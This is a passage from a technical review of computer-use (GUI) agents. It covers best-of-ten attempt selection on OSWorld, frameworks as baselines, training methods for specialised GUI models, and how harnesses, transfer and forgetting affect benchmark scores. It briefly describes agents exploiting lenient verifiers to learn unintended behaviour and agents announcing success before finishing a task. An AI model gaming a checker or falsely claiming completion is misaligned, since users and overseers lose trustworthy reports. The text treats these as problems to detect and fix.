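The same agent often succeeds on one attempt at a task and fails on the next. An agent that used the smaller Jedi-3B was run four times on a Windows benchmark with the same setup. Its success rate ranged from 28.7% to 32.5%, but it completed 44.0% of the tasks in at least one run. An agent that could tell whether it had succeeded would therefore complete many more tasks by retrying its failures.

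Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built such a system, Behavior Judge, on top of Agent S3. It works as follows:

1. Agent S3 attempts the task ten times, each time from an identical copy of the starting state.
2. For every action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after and writes down what changed. For clicks, it also gets a marker at the clicked point and an enlarged view of the area, so that it can notice a click that missed.
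3. A judging model receives the ten resulting summaries, with the first and last screenshots of each attempt, and picks one attempt in a single multiple-choice question.

The benchmark's verifier then scores only the chosen attempt. With GPT-5, single attempts succeeded on 62.6% of the tasks on average, and the chosen attempts on 69.9%. In a test with the smaller GPT-5 Mini, a judge that graded each attempt separately raised the success rate only from 49.8% to 50.4%, while Behavior Judge, which compares the attempts with one another, raised it to 60.2%.

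The judge's choice could affect the result on 159 of the 361 tasks, where the ten attempts included both successes and failures. It picked a successful attempt on 78.4% of them. These figures imply that a perfect judge would have scored about 79% overall. The paper also reports an accuracy of 92.8% based on human review, which found that OSWorld's scripts had rejected some correct work. But the reviewers examined only the cases the scripts had marked as wrong, so their check could raise the judge's accuracy but not lower it.

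This method uses more computing to improve reliability. One attempt cost an average of $0.72, so ten cost about $7.20, not counting the cost of judging. The method also needs ten identical starting points, which are easy to create on a virtual machine but not on someone's own computer. If the task is to send an email, ten attempts might send ten emails. The 69.9% is a fair measure of what the whole procedure achieves on OSWorld, but comparing it with another model's single attempt gives Agent S3 nine extra chances.

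### Frameworks as baselines

Many frameworks that run a general-purpose planner without further training contain a specialised GUI model. GTA1, for example, pairs o3 with a grounding model descended from UI-TARS-1.5-7B. This combination scored 53.1% on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps, compared with 23.0% for o3 alone and 27.4% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone. The two models seem to have complementary strengths, although GTA1's extra proposals and spreadsheet function also contributed. Crediting the result to only one type of model would overlook either o3's planning or the grounding model's GUI training.

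Such a framework is a suitable baseline for another complete system, because a user who wants work done may not care which part does it. It can also test a single component. For example, a developer can replace Jedi-7B with a new grounding model and keep o3, the prompt and the step budget the same. The framework can't provide an out-of-the-box score for o3 or an estimate of what GUI training would add to o3.

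Even when a result names the planner, other models may have contributed to the score. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3 ten times with an open-weight Qwen3-VL model, which averaged 33.3%. When the same Qwen model also summarized and judged the attempts, the score rose to 40.9%. With GPT-5 in both roles it reached 51.5%, though Qwen had still carried out every attempt. Listing this result under "Qwen3-VL" would credit that model with more than ten points that came from using GPT-5.

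### Frameworks around the models of 2026

General-purpose models have since become much better at operating a screen alone. By August 2026, the leaderboard listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%, both without a framework or code. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework, was still first with 90.2%. Its entry allows code and doesn't name the underlying model, so readers can't tell how much the framework added.

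A closer comparison is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside a framework called Pointer Agent. The 9.4-point gain is much smaller than o3's 28-point gain with Jedi-7B, partly because Sonnet 4.6 already completed most of the tasks alone and had less room to improve. Pointer Agent is also allowed to issue code, which Sonnet 4.6 alone could not do, so part of the gain could have come from scripts.

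The choice of framework still matters. Claude Opus 4.5 was tested in four frameworks with one attempt per task and a 100-step budget, and it scored from 66.0% in Agent S3 to 76.3% in VLAA-GUI, both of which are allowed to issue code. On phones, one framework has completed every task in AndroidWorld. But a framework can also leave scores unchanged or lower them, as happened with Gemini 3 Flash on WindowsWorld.

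The evidence therefore favours frameworks for Sonnet 4.6, at least when the frameworks may use code. Similar evidence is missing for the strongest models on the leaderboard, Fable 5 and Opus 5, because they are listed only without a framework.

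## How is a specialised GUI model trained?

Papers use the label "specialised GUI model" for two kinds of model. A grounding-only model, such as Jedi-7B, locates a described target but can't decide what to click, so it needs a planner. A whole-task model receives the user's instruction and outputs one action after another until the task is finished. UI-Mate, Qwen-UI-Agent, UI-TARS-2, OpenCUA and Alibaba's GUI-Owl-1.5 are whole-task models. A whole-task model can also do the grounding inside a framework, and WindowsWorld used UI-TARS-1.5-7B this way.

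The difference between grounding models and whole-task models matters when both appear in one table. *ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro completed 55.6% of 117 phone tasks with the grounding model UI-Ins-7B, while the whole-task model MAI-UI-8B completed 19.7% alone. The two specialised models are about the same size, but Gemini did the planning for UI-Ins-7B, so the gap is poor evidence of which model had better GUI training.

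Both kinds have precursors from 2024. *SeeClick* trained a model on automatically collected web and phone data to locate screen elements, but the model needed further training on task data before it could carry out multi-step tasks. CogAgent was another early attempt to have one model both read the screen and act on it.

### The starting model and the order of training

Developers of GUI models start from a model that can already read text and images. For UI-Mate, Tencent's researchers took two of Alibaba's general-purpose models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. They fine-tuned each one on recorded examples of computer use, then trained it by reinforcement learning on live virtual computers.

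The other developers use much the same order, but some add a stage at the beginning. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes starting with continued pre-training on tutorials, instructional videos and demonstrations. ByteDance also repeats the whole sequence. The newest model generates trajectories, the good ones go into the next round of fine-tuning, and the poor ones go back into pre-training, where quality matters less.

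In *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar early stage for GUI-Owl-1.5, which they built on Qwen3-VL. They turned software manuals and forum posts into questions and answers. They also trained the model to predict how a screen would change after a given action, such as a dialog box opening.

### The training data

The simplest GUI training examples pair a screenshot and a description of a target with the target's position. Labelled screenshots of professional software are scarce, so to train GUI-Owl-1.5, Xu and colleagues had multimodal models generate new ones from labelled elements and reference screens, then check and correct them. They also combined single-window screenshots into crowded desktops without letting any window cover the target. To teach the model to recognise when a target is missing, they matched requests with screens at random and kept the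 pairs in which several models judged the request impossible.

Developers need trajectories to show a model how to complete a task, because grounding pairs don't. People can record these trajectories. Tencent's researchers collected human recordings because agents produce usable trajectories mainly for tasks they can already do. They also reused task instructions from AgentNet, a dataset that was released with *OpenCUA* and draws on what real users do on their computers.

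Raw recordings need to be corrected and annotated before training. If the recorder saves the "before" screenshot slightly late, the cursor may already be on the correct button, and a model could learn to click wherever the cursor is. Tencent's researchers replace such a screenshot with an earlier one. Recordings also show what a person clicked but not why, so a teacher model writes the reasoning for each step without changing the recorded action.

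ByteDance's researchers tried adding reasoning afterwards but gave up because they found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. Instead, they had annotators think aloud while working on their own computers. Some annotators were experts. Others were novices facing unfamiliar tasks, and their recordings show how people explore and recover. Tencent's method is presumably cheaper, but its explanations are a model's guesses at why someone clicked.

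The third source is agents' attempts at tasks, which developers filter before use. For UI-Mate, a judging model first discards attempts where the task was impossible or the environment was broken. It then lists every requirement in the instruction and keeps the attempt only if the screenshots and actions provide evidence that the agent met each one. The agent's own statement that it has finished doesn't count as evidence.

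This strict rule wastes the good parts of failed attempts. Xu and colleagues divide each task into subtasks and keep a failed trajectory up to the last subtask the agent completed. For Qwen-UI-Agent, Alibaba's MAI-UI team uses a judge that also keeps later stretches in which the agent noticed a mistake and returned to a valid path. The team reports that fine-tuning on these selected steps worked at least as well as fine-tuning on complete trajectories that had passed a programmed verifier.

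General-purpose models help produce much of the training data for specialised GUI models. Xu and colleagues used proprietary models, such as Claude 4.5, to describe the screen changes that GUI-Owl-1.5 learned to predict. The MAI-UI team used "strong foundation models" to write tasks and judge attempts. A specialised model therefore learns partly from the same kind of models that papers compare it with.

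More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help, because automatically generated tasks tend to be short and confined to one application. Tencent's researchers sort their tasks by application and operation and generate more where they have few. Performance on tasks spanning several applications rose by 15.5 percentage points, though they call the evidence correlational. They also found that realistic files make tasks harder. Office files retrieved from public sources were about six times as large as files written by a language model, and trajectories that used them averaged 58.4 steps instead of 38.5.

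### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the recorded response at each turn. A turn is one screenshot followed by one model response, which may contain several actions. UI-Mate receives the instruction, the recent history and the current screenshot, and the target is the recorded reasoning followed by the recorded action. For one turn, the loss is:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ₖ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁), summed over *k* = 1, …, *n*

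Here *c* is everything the model received, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the recorded response, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token based on *c* and the tokens before it. The loss is the average negative log probability of the recorded tokens, so it falls as the model assigns them higher probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Suppose a response had three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the last being part of a click's coordinates. The loss would be about 0.47. If training raised the 0.3 to 0.8, the loss would fall to about 0.14.

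This kind of training has the same limitation as static tests, because the loss counts only the recorded action as correct, even when another would work as well.

It also leaves the model unprepared for its own mistakes, because a skilled person's recording rarely includes the wrong menus that the model will open. To address this, ByteDance had people supervise live attempts by UI-TARS-2. At each step the model proposed actions, and the annotator accepted one or entered a better one, so the recordings included the screens that the model's own choices led to.

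MAI-UI adds a separate training stage for recurring errors, such as announcing success before pressing "send". This stage uses screens on which the model tends to go wrong and scores single actions on them. The score depends on whether the action has the right type and the right target or text, with penalties for pointless repetition and for wrongly taking sensitive actions. This is already reinforcement learning, but the reward depends on one action instead of a finished task.

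### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

According to the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), in 2024 DigiRL was among the first projects to show that reinforcement learning on live devices could substantially outperform supervised fine-tuning. In UI-Mate's version of this training, the model attempts a task on a virtual computer, and the verifier inspects the final state and returns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, regardless of the route the model took.

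A reward of 1 may only mean that the task was easy, so UI-Mate and Qwen-UI-Agent use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task by the same version of the model. In its plain form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's advantage. With two successes (reward 1) and two failures (reward 0), the average is 0.5, so the successes get +0.5 and the failures −0.5. Training then makes the responses in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. A clipping rule limits how much each update can gain by changing a response's probability.

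The MAI-UI team also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does. Tencent's researchers leave this out because it magnifies rare outcomes. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 0.875 without the division and about 2.6 with it. A single lucky success or verifier error could then have a large effect on the model.

If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often with hard tasks. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail every attempt in a group of eight about 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

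Xu and colleagues therefore run extra attempts and select a training group from them at random. If the group contains only failures but the larger pool contains a success, they swap one success in. With 32 attempts instead of eight, the chance of having no success to use falls to about 3%. They argue that random selection keeps the training groups representative of the model's behaviour, but the swap makes rare successes more common in the groups than in the model's actual attempts. The MAI-UI team instead uses most of its computing on tasks that the model sometimes completes, and occasionally retries the others in case they have become learnable.

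ByteDance's researchers train UI-TARS-2 with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead of relying on comparisons within a group. PPO trains a second model, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from the attempt so far. The advantage depends on how the outcome compares with that prediction. A poorly trained value model gives misleading advantages, so the researchers train it until its predictions settle before using it to train UI-TARS-2.

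### A correction for long failures

Plain GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, and failed attempts tend to have more turns because the agent keeps trying things. Long failures can therefore dominate the training. Tencent's researchers correct for this by weighting the group's average by the number of turns:

weighted mean = Σ *T*ᵢ*R*ᵢ / Σ *T*ᵢ

*T*ᵢ is the number of turns in attempt *i*, and *R*ᵢ is its reward. If four attempts take 10, 10, 20 and 40 turns and only the first two succeed, the weighted mean is (10 + 10) / 80 = 0.25, whereas the plain mean is 0.5.

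| Attempt | Reward | Turns | Advantage per turn, plain mean | Total | Advantage per turn, weighted mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | +0.5 | +5 | +0.75 | +7.5 |
| B | 1 | 10 | +0.5 | +5 | +0.75 | +7.5 |
| C | 0 | 20 | −0.5 | −10 | −0.25 | −5 |
| D | 0 | 40 | −0.5 | −20 | −0.25 | −10 |
| All | | 80 | | −20 | | 0 |

With the plain mean, the failures contribute −30 in total and the successes only +10. Most of the training would then discourage what the model did in the failed attempts, including many sensible clicks. The weighted mean balances the totals at −15 and +15. Tencent's researchers make a similar adjustment for tokens, because the model also tends to write longer reasoning when an attempt is going badly.

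The correction doesn't identify which turn caused a failure, so if attempt D went wrong at turn 39, its first 38 turns still get −0.25 each. UI-Mate's developers tested an optional remedy, in which a teacher model marks the steps that made progress or caused errors, and training gives those steps more weight. Combined with extra practice in applications where the model was weak, this often reached similar performance in less than half as many updates, but it didn't consistently improve the final success rate.

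Tang and colleagues are more optimistic about step-level credit. Their two-billion-parameter phone model completed 14.5% of 117 tasks after training with plain GRPO and 17.1% with a method that also compares individual steps, a difference of three tasks. The second version also had a judging model score every step, so it is unclear which change helped.

### Making tasks and checking verifiers

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of tasks with a reliable verifier for each, far more than people can write by hand. The MAI-UI team used coding agents to produce about 10,000 tasks with verifiers. Tencent's researchers generate an instruction, a starting state, an example of a correct final state and a verifier for each task. The verifier must return 1 for the correct final state and 0 for the untouched starting state, so that an agent isn't rewarded for doing nothing.

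A verifier can pass both tests and still be wrong. For the task of duplicating the last two slides of a ten-slide presentation, a verifier that only checks for twelve slides would return 0 for the starting file and 1 for the correct one, but it would also accept a file with two blank slides added. Another verifier might require an exact match with the example file and reject a presentation in which each copy directly follows its original.

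To test a verifier, Tencent's researchers alter a correct result into a plausible wrong one, which the verifier should reject, and construct a different correct result, which it should accept. They also review real attempts for shortcuts. They send verifiers that fail back for repair, because discarding them would remove many of the hardest tasks.

These extra checks seem necessary, because an audit by a language model found that about 18% of the verifiers that had passed the 0-and-1 test still didn't match their instructions. Of the faulty ones, 40% were too strict, 23% made meaningless checks and 19% checked the wrong thing. The smaller UI-Mate model was more sensitive to such errors and more readily learned partial or unintended behaviour from lenient verifiers.

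Tencent's researchers also use one agent to build the task and another to write the verifier, an idea they take from *CUA-Gym* (2026). The second agent works from the task description and the final state, without information about how the first produced its example. This should make the two agents less likely to share a misunderstanding.

Some tasks have no state that a program can easily check. For open-ended web tasks, ByteDance's researchers train UI-TARS-2 itself to act as the judge. It scores each attempt from the text of the attempt and the last five screenshots. *CUA-Gym* warns that errors by judging models can destabilise reinforcement learning. A model that judges its own attempts may also miss the mistakes it made in them. *VeriCUA* (2026) tries to make judges more reliable by training one to investigate the final state of the device, in up to two rounds, instead of only scoring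 recorded screenshots.

### Training on phones

Phone apps need a phone's operating system, so developers train on emulated phones, real ones or both. Emulators suit reinforcement learning because a developer can reset them and run many at once. They also allow full access to the system, so a verifier can check an app's database, as in AndroidWorld's text-message task. The MAI-UI team rebuilt its Android environment to run more emulators, with each phone as a lightweight container on an ordinary server. The team can run up to 10,000 environments at once across phones, desktops and websites.

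But an emulator with 20 prepared apps leaves out much of what happens on a real phone, where apps change their layout, show pop-ups, ask for permissions and check that the user is human. The MAI-UI team considers these problems especially severe in Chinese apps and therefore also trains Qwen-UI-Agent on more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps. Each phone can run several apps on separate virtual screens, which increased about twentyfold the number of attempts the phones could handle. A second agent plays the user and supplies missing information or approves a payment.

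Scoring is harder on real phones. Tang and colleagues note that ordinary phones don't give a verifier full access to the system, so a model has to judge success from the screen, and people have to write the tasks by hand. A lost connection can also end an attempt in which the agent did everything right. The MAI-UI team uses a judging model to separate such failures from the agent's own mistakes, and takes faulty phones out of use until someone has checked them.

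Training one model for both phones and desktops is also difficult because the two have different actions and conventions. Xu and colleagues found that phone and desktop examples in the same batch often pulled the model's parameters in opposite directions, so they train GUI-Owl-1.5 on one type of device at a time. The MAI-UI team fine-tunes a separate expert for each domain, with some data from the others mixed in, then merges the experts into one model.

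UI-TARS-2 also combines separately trained models. ByteDance's researchers use reinforcement learning to train different versions on web research, general web tasks, games and other work, then take a weighted average of their parameters. This can work because all the versions started from the same fine-tuned model and remain similar enough to average. The researchers report that the merged model does almost as well in each area as the best specialist, without having to be trained on everything together.

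## What does GUI training add to a model, and what does it cost?

Comparing a specialised model with a frontier model shows little about the effect of GUI training, because the two differ in many other ways. Tencent's UI-Mate-9B scored 66.2% on OSWorld-Verified and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, but that gap could exist even if Tencent's GUI training were excellent.

A same-base comparison tests one model before and after GUI training, so the architecture, parameter count and earlier training are the same in both tests. A real change in the score must come from the added training or from a change in how the testers ran the model.

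The way testers run a model can greatly affect its score. In *OpenGCUA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the scores of eight models without further training. They let the models write short programs and choose when to take a screenshot, and the average partial score on OSWorld 2.0 rose by 19.6 points.

### Before and after training

The table below gives the main same-base results. OSWorkerBench is Tencent's set of 100 long office tasks. WebArena tests agents on self-hosted websites, and UI-Vision is a static test of finding elements in desktop software.

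| Base model | After GUI training | Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | UI-Mate-27B | OSWorld-Verified | 52.5% | 77.0% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ScaleCUA-Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorld-Verified | 41.8% | 68.7% | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ScaleCUA-Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorkerBench | 5.05% | 16.33% | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen-UI-Agent | WebArena | 41.5% | 73.6% | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen-UI-Agent | UI-Vision | 46.6% | 70.0% | 23.4 |
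| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | OpenCUA-72B | OSWorld-Verified | 5.0% | 45.0% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | AndroidWorld | 57.3% | 69.8% | 12.5 |

The developers confirm these starting points in their papers, except that Xu and colleagues name only the Qwen3-VL family for GUI-Owl-1.5, so the last row pairs versions of the same size and type.

UI-Mate has the best-matched comparison on OSWorld-Verified, because Tencent's researchers ran both it and Qwen3.6-27B with the benchmark's official code. The gain was similar on WindowsAgentArena, a set of about 150 Windows tasks, where the score rose from 47.1% to 66.2%.

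On OSWorkerBench, UI-Mate-27B completed 41.00% of the tasks, and its base model completed 23.33%. UI-Mate kept its earlier reasoning in context throughout each task, while the other models used their usual OSWorld settings. When Tencent's researchers kept the earlier reasoning only at test time, scores rose by 2.27 to 3.43 points, so this difference in settings probably explains only a small part of the 17.67-point gain.

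Of the two ScaleCUA rows, the OSWorkerBench comparison is more reliable because Tencent's researchers tested both models. The OSWorld-Verified scores come from different papers. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists the trained model's score as the mean of four runs with 50 steps, but *SCALECUA* (2026) gives no step budget for the base model's 41.8%, so the two models may have had different step limits.

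The 32.1-point gain on WebArena is the least certain. The MAI-UI team corrected wrong reference answers and faulty grading scripts in the benchmark before testing Qwen-UI-Agent. The team marks the baseline scores it measured itself, but the base model's 41.5% is unmarked. If that score came from the uncorrected test, some of the gain came from better grading.

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives its own UI-Vision results for both Qwen-UI-Agent and its base model, Qwen3.5-27B, but the base's score looks oddly low. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a related model that uses only three billion parameters per token, beat it with 52.3%, yet scored below it on all four of the report's other grounding tests. Training improved Qwen3.5-27B by only 1.4 to 10.6 points on those four tests, so UI-Vision makes the benefit of training for grounding look unusually large.

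OpenCUA-72B's 40-point gain is the largest in the table because its base model could barely operate a computer. GUI training has less to add to later Qwen models. EvoCUA-32B, for instance, gained 15.7 points over Qwen3-VL-32B.

More accurate target location doesn't explain all of these gains. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test with high-resolution professional software, EvoCUA-32B scored lower than its base (49.8% against 57.1%), yet it completed far more OSWorld tasks. *OpenCUA* shows a similar contrast between two models of different origin. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and the smaller OpenCUA-A3B scored about the same on a grounding test built from OSWorld screens (46.5% and 48.6%), but 3.9% and 19.9% on full OSWorld tasks.

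GUI training adds, among other things, the ability to keep making progress over more steps. When the budget rose from 15 steps to 100, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained only 0.6 points, while the GUI-trained OpenCUA-72B gained 6.0.

Giving a model more actions can also raise its score. Xue and colleagues break down EvoCUA-32B's 15.7-point gain by stage and attribute 4.84 points, almost a third, to a revised action list. They note that without triple clicks and Shift shortcuts, an agent effectively can't do some complex spreadsheet edits. The 4.84 points count towards EvoCUA's overall performance, but they aren't evidence that the training data improved the model's judgement.

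### Unfamiliar apps and tasks

A model may improve on software that resembles its training data without improving much elsewhere. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) measured this difference on phones, using the AndroidControl dataset. The training set contains 13,604 recorded tasks, and the test sets include apps, app categories and kinds of task absent from the training set.

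The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2S, a Google language model that received each screen as text, and scored it one step at a time. When the instruction gave only the overall goal, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 19.5% to 71.5% on tasks similar to the training data.

On the full test sets, the trained model got 70.8% of steps right on familiar tasks, but 58.5% in new apps and 57.4% in new categories of app. When the instructions spelled out every step, accuracy fell less, from 83.2% on familiar tasks to 78.5% in new apps. The model's ability to carry out a described step therefore transferred better to new apps than its ability to decide which step to take.

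Going from 1,000 recordings to all 13,604 added 13.2 points on familiar tasks but only 7.4 in new apps. To complete 95% of five-step tasks, a model would need about 99% accuracy per step, because 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. The researchers estimated that this would take two million recordings for familiar tasks and 150 million for unfamiliar ones.

The second estimate is about 11,000 times the size of their dataset, so the exact number is not very reliable. It also assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake. Still, the results gave good reason to doubt that copying human recordings would be enough. Developers in 2026 also use reinforcement learning and start from much stronger models.

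OSWorkerBench shows that the problem remains. Its 100 tasks cover 41 applications, and 99 of the tasks need at least two. Slack appears in 65 tasks and Gmail in 34. In 67 tasks, the agent must carry information or unfinished work across several stages. For example, it may have to find a value in one application, do other work, and then enter the value somewhere else. Each attempt is limited to 200 steps.

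The verifier gives two scores. Strict success requires every final condition, while progress is the weighted share of checkpoints that the agent has met:

progress = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of checkpoint *i*, and *c*ᵢ is its score from 0 to 1. If an agent updates a customer record correctly (weight 3) but doesn't notify the team (weight 1), it gets 75% for progress and zero for strict success. The next table uses strict success for OSWorkerBench.

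| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena | OSWorkerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8% | 37.5% | 5.05% |
| ScaleCUA-Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | 38.1% | 16.33% |
| UI-Mate-9B | 66.2% | 61.7% | 34.00% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52.5% | 47.1% | 23.33% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 56.7% | 56.5% | 16.00% |

ScaleCUA-9B beats Qwen3.6-27B, which has had no specialised GUI training after release, by 16.2 points on OSWorld-Verified, but trails it by 9.0 points on WindowsAgentArena and 7.0 on OSWorkerBench. This may be because the larger model copes better with long tasks and unfamiliar software, or because ScaleCUA's training suits OSWorld better than other tests.

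Size can't be the whole explanation. UI-Mate-9B has the same base and size as ScaleCUA-9B, yet it beats Qwen3.6-27B on all three tests. EvoCUA-32B is larger than Qwen3.6-27B but scores lower on OSWorkerBench. However, EvoCUA's base is from an older generation, so some of Qwen3.6-27B's advantage may come from better general training.

Comparing ScaleCUA with its own base model favours the second explanation, because the two are the same size. Training added 26.9 points on OSWorld-Verified, 11.3 on OSWorkerBench and 0.6 (about one task) on WindowsAgentArena. Some of what the model learned carried over, since it completed about three times as many office tasks as its base, but the gains were much smaller outside OSWorld.

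ScaleCUA's score on WindowsAgentArena is surprisingly low, given that the benchmark shares several open-source programs with OSWorld. Tencent's researchers ran the test with settings adapted from ScaleCUA's OSWorld configuration, and those settings could have lowered its score if they suited Windows poorly. A test by ScaleCUA's own developers would help show whether they did.

UI-Mate's lead on OSWorkerBench calls for similar caution, because Tencent built both the model and the benchmark, and deliberately weighted the training tasks towards office work. Other researchers designed the Windows test, so UI-Mate's score on it is better evidence of transfer.

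*CUA-Master* (2026) extends the comparison to Macs. The CUA-Master model started from Qwen3.5-27B, and UI-Mate-27B from the newer Qwen3.6-27B.

| Model | WindowsAgentArena | Mac version of OSWorld | Mac AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 44.3 |
| CUA-Master-27B | 56.2 | 43.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.4 | 40.7 | 55.3 |
| UI-Mate-27B | 63.2 | 37.1 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.4 | 39.2 | 56.6 |

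CUA-Master scored 12.6 to 15.6 points higher than its base model on all three tests. UI-Mate gained 15.8 points on Windows but lost 3.6 and 9.8 points on the two Mac tests. These figures come from a competitor, but its Windows scores for UI-Mate and Qwen3.6-27B are close to Tencent's own, which makes a badly configured test less likely. The training that helped UI-Mate on Windows seems to have made it worse on Macs, possibly because it learned habits such as pressing Ctrl+C, where a Mac needs Command+C.

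A newer general-purpose model can also improve scores almost as much as GUI training does. Qwen3.8-27B, a later general-purpose model of the same size, scored 13.7 points above Qwen3.5-27B on Windows, close to the 15.5 points that CUA-Master's training added. Some of Qwen3.8's gain may come from GUI data in its own training.

Training on several operating systems can help. The OpenCUA developers first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 7,000 recordings from Ubuntu, and it completed 9.8% of OSWorld's tasks. With 10,000 Ubuntu recordings and 17,000 from Windows and Macs, it completed 18.5%. Some of the gain must come from the extra Ubuntu recordings, but the Windows and Mac data evidently did no serious harm. Models trained on Ubuntu data still did better on OSWorld than models trained on Windows and Mac data, which did better on WindowsAgentArena.

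A trained model may still lack the procedure for a particular job. Tencent's researchers gave UI-Mate-27B a demonstration for each of 33 OSWorkerBench tasks, taken from a stronger agent's successful attempt. Strict success rose from 17.2% to 35.4%. For recurring office work, showing the agent what to do once could improve results about as much as a large round of training. But these demonstrations matched the test tasks exactly, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would adapt a procedure to a new case.

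### The cost to other abilities

Training a model heavily on one kind of work can damage its other skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes an extreme case outside GUI work. The developers of Goedel-Prover-V2 trained a general model on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, then applied reinforcement learning on more mathematics. The model's accuracy on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, fell from 89.4% to nearly zero.

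Qwen-UI-Agent shows that intensive GUI training does not always have this effect. The MAI-UI team compared it with its base model on seven general benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, charts and following instructions, and the scores never differed by more than 1.1 points. On six benchmarks of agent skills, Qwen-UI-Agent scored higher than its base on five and lower on QwenClawBench (44.2 against 48.5).

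One of Qwen-UI-Agent's larger gains was on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line test. This is unsurprising, because the team trained the model to use shell commands as well as clicks.

The team attributes the retention to a small share of general examples in the fine-tuning data. It gave the starting model questions in mathematics, coding, search and other areas, kept the correct answers, and trained on them alongside the GUI data. Training on questions the model could already answer preserved its abilities much better than training on harder questions it got wrong. The easier examples reinforced existing skills in the model's own style instead of shifting it towards something new, as the harder ones did.

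Older GUI models scored far lower in the same set of tests:

| Model | Base | MMMU-Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | BFCL-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | (itself a base) | 73.5 | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 72.4 | 50.1 | 74.2 |
| EvoCUA-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.4 | 5.6 | 48.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Qwen3-VL | 39.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 |
| OpenCUA-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31.0 | 9.0 | 28.3 |

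These low scores don't show whether GUI training made the models worse, because the older models have different bases and the MAI-UI team didn't test those bases. OpenCUA-72B's 9.0 on Terminal-Bench might be a large drop from the score of its base, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, or no drop at all. The same is true of GUI-Owl's zero. Measuring any loss would require running each base in the same harness.

The test setup can also change these scores a lot. The MAI-UI team reports a score of 31.0 for OpenCUA-72B on the exam benchmark MMMU-Pro, while Xue and colleagues report 43.0. That 12-point difference is larger than many of the losses a researcher might want to detect.

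Xue and colleagues compared EvoCUA-32B with its base model, Qwen3-VL-32B, taking most of the base model's scores from other reports. Scores fell from 68.1 to 59.2 on MMMU-Pro and from 85.9 to 80.4 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images. Scores for reading text in images barely changed. On MMMU, which is easier than MMMU-Pro, the 32B model lost 10.0 points and the 8B version lost 12.0.

The losses were much smaller when Xue and colleagues applied the same method to OpenCUA-72B. Its MMMU score fell by 1.5 points, while its MMMU-Pro score rose by 3.5. They blame Qwen3-VL's larger losses on the general examples in the training mixture. They had prepared these examples for OpenCUA and reused them for Qwen3-VL because they were short of time. The examples contained no written reasoning, but this Qwen3-VL model normally reasons at length before it answers. After training, its average output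 on general tests fell from 3,620 tokens to 2,514.

This explanation fits the MAI-UI team's finding that a model keeps its abilities best when it trains on answers in its own style. The explanation is likely but unproved, because neither group reports a test that changes only the style of the general data.

Some lost abilities may also be recoverable. Training Goedel-Prover on just 100 examples of tool use in mathematics substantially improved its function calling in general, which suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. It is not yet known whether the same would work for a GUI model.

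Training can protect a model's general abilities without weakening its computer use. An OpenCUA model trained without general text, but with about the same amount of GUI data, did slightly worse on computer tasks than one trained with both.

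## How much of a score comes from the harness?

Changing only the harness can reverse the ranking of two models. Zhao and colleagues ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash Next on the same 55 OSWorld tasks with two different action interfaces, the sets of functions a model can call to click, type and scroll. With one interface, Kimi K3 scored 87.66% and Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 28.90%. With the other, Kimi K3 fell to 32.72% and Qwen3.8 Flash Next rose to 81.64%. Readers of a benchmark that offered only one of these interfaces would have seen a gap of at least 48 points and could not have known that the other interface reversed it.

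They call the drop in score from leaving a customised harness the Harness Tax. To measure the effect more widely, they built 126 harnesses from interchangeable parts and ran eight general-purpose models once on every task in every harness, for a total of more than 55,000 attempts. Each attempt allowed up to 50 model decisions, and the scores include partial credit.

### The parts of the 126 harnesses

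The table shows the model output for the same click under each of the three action interfaces, given a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot.

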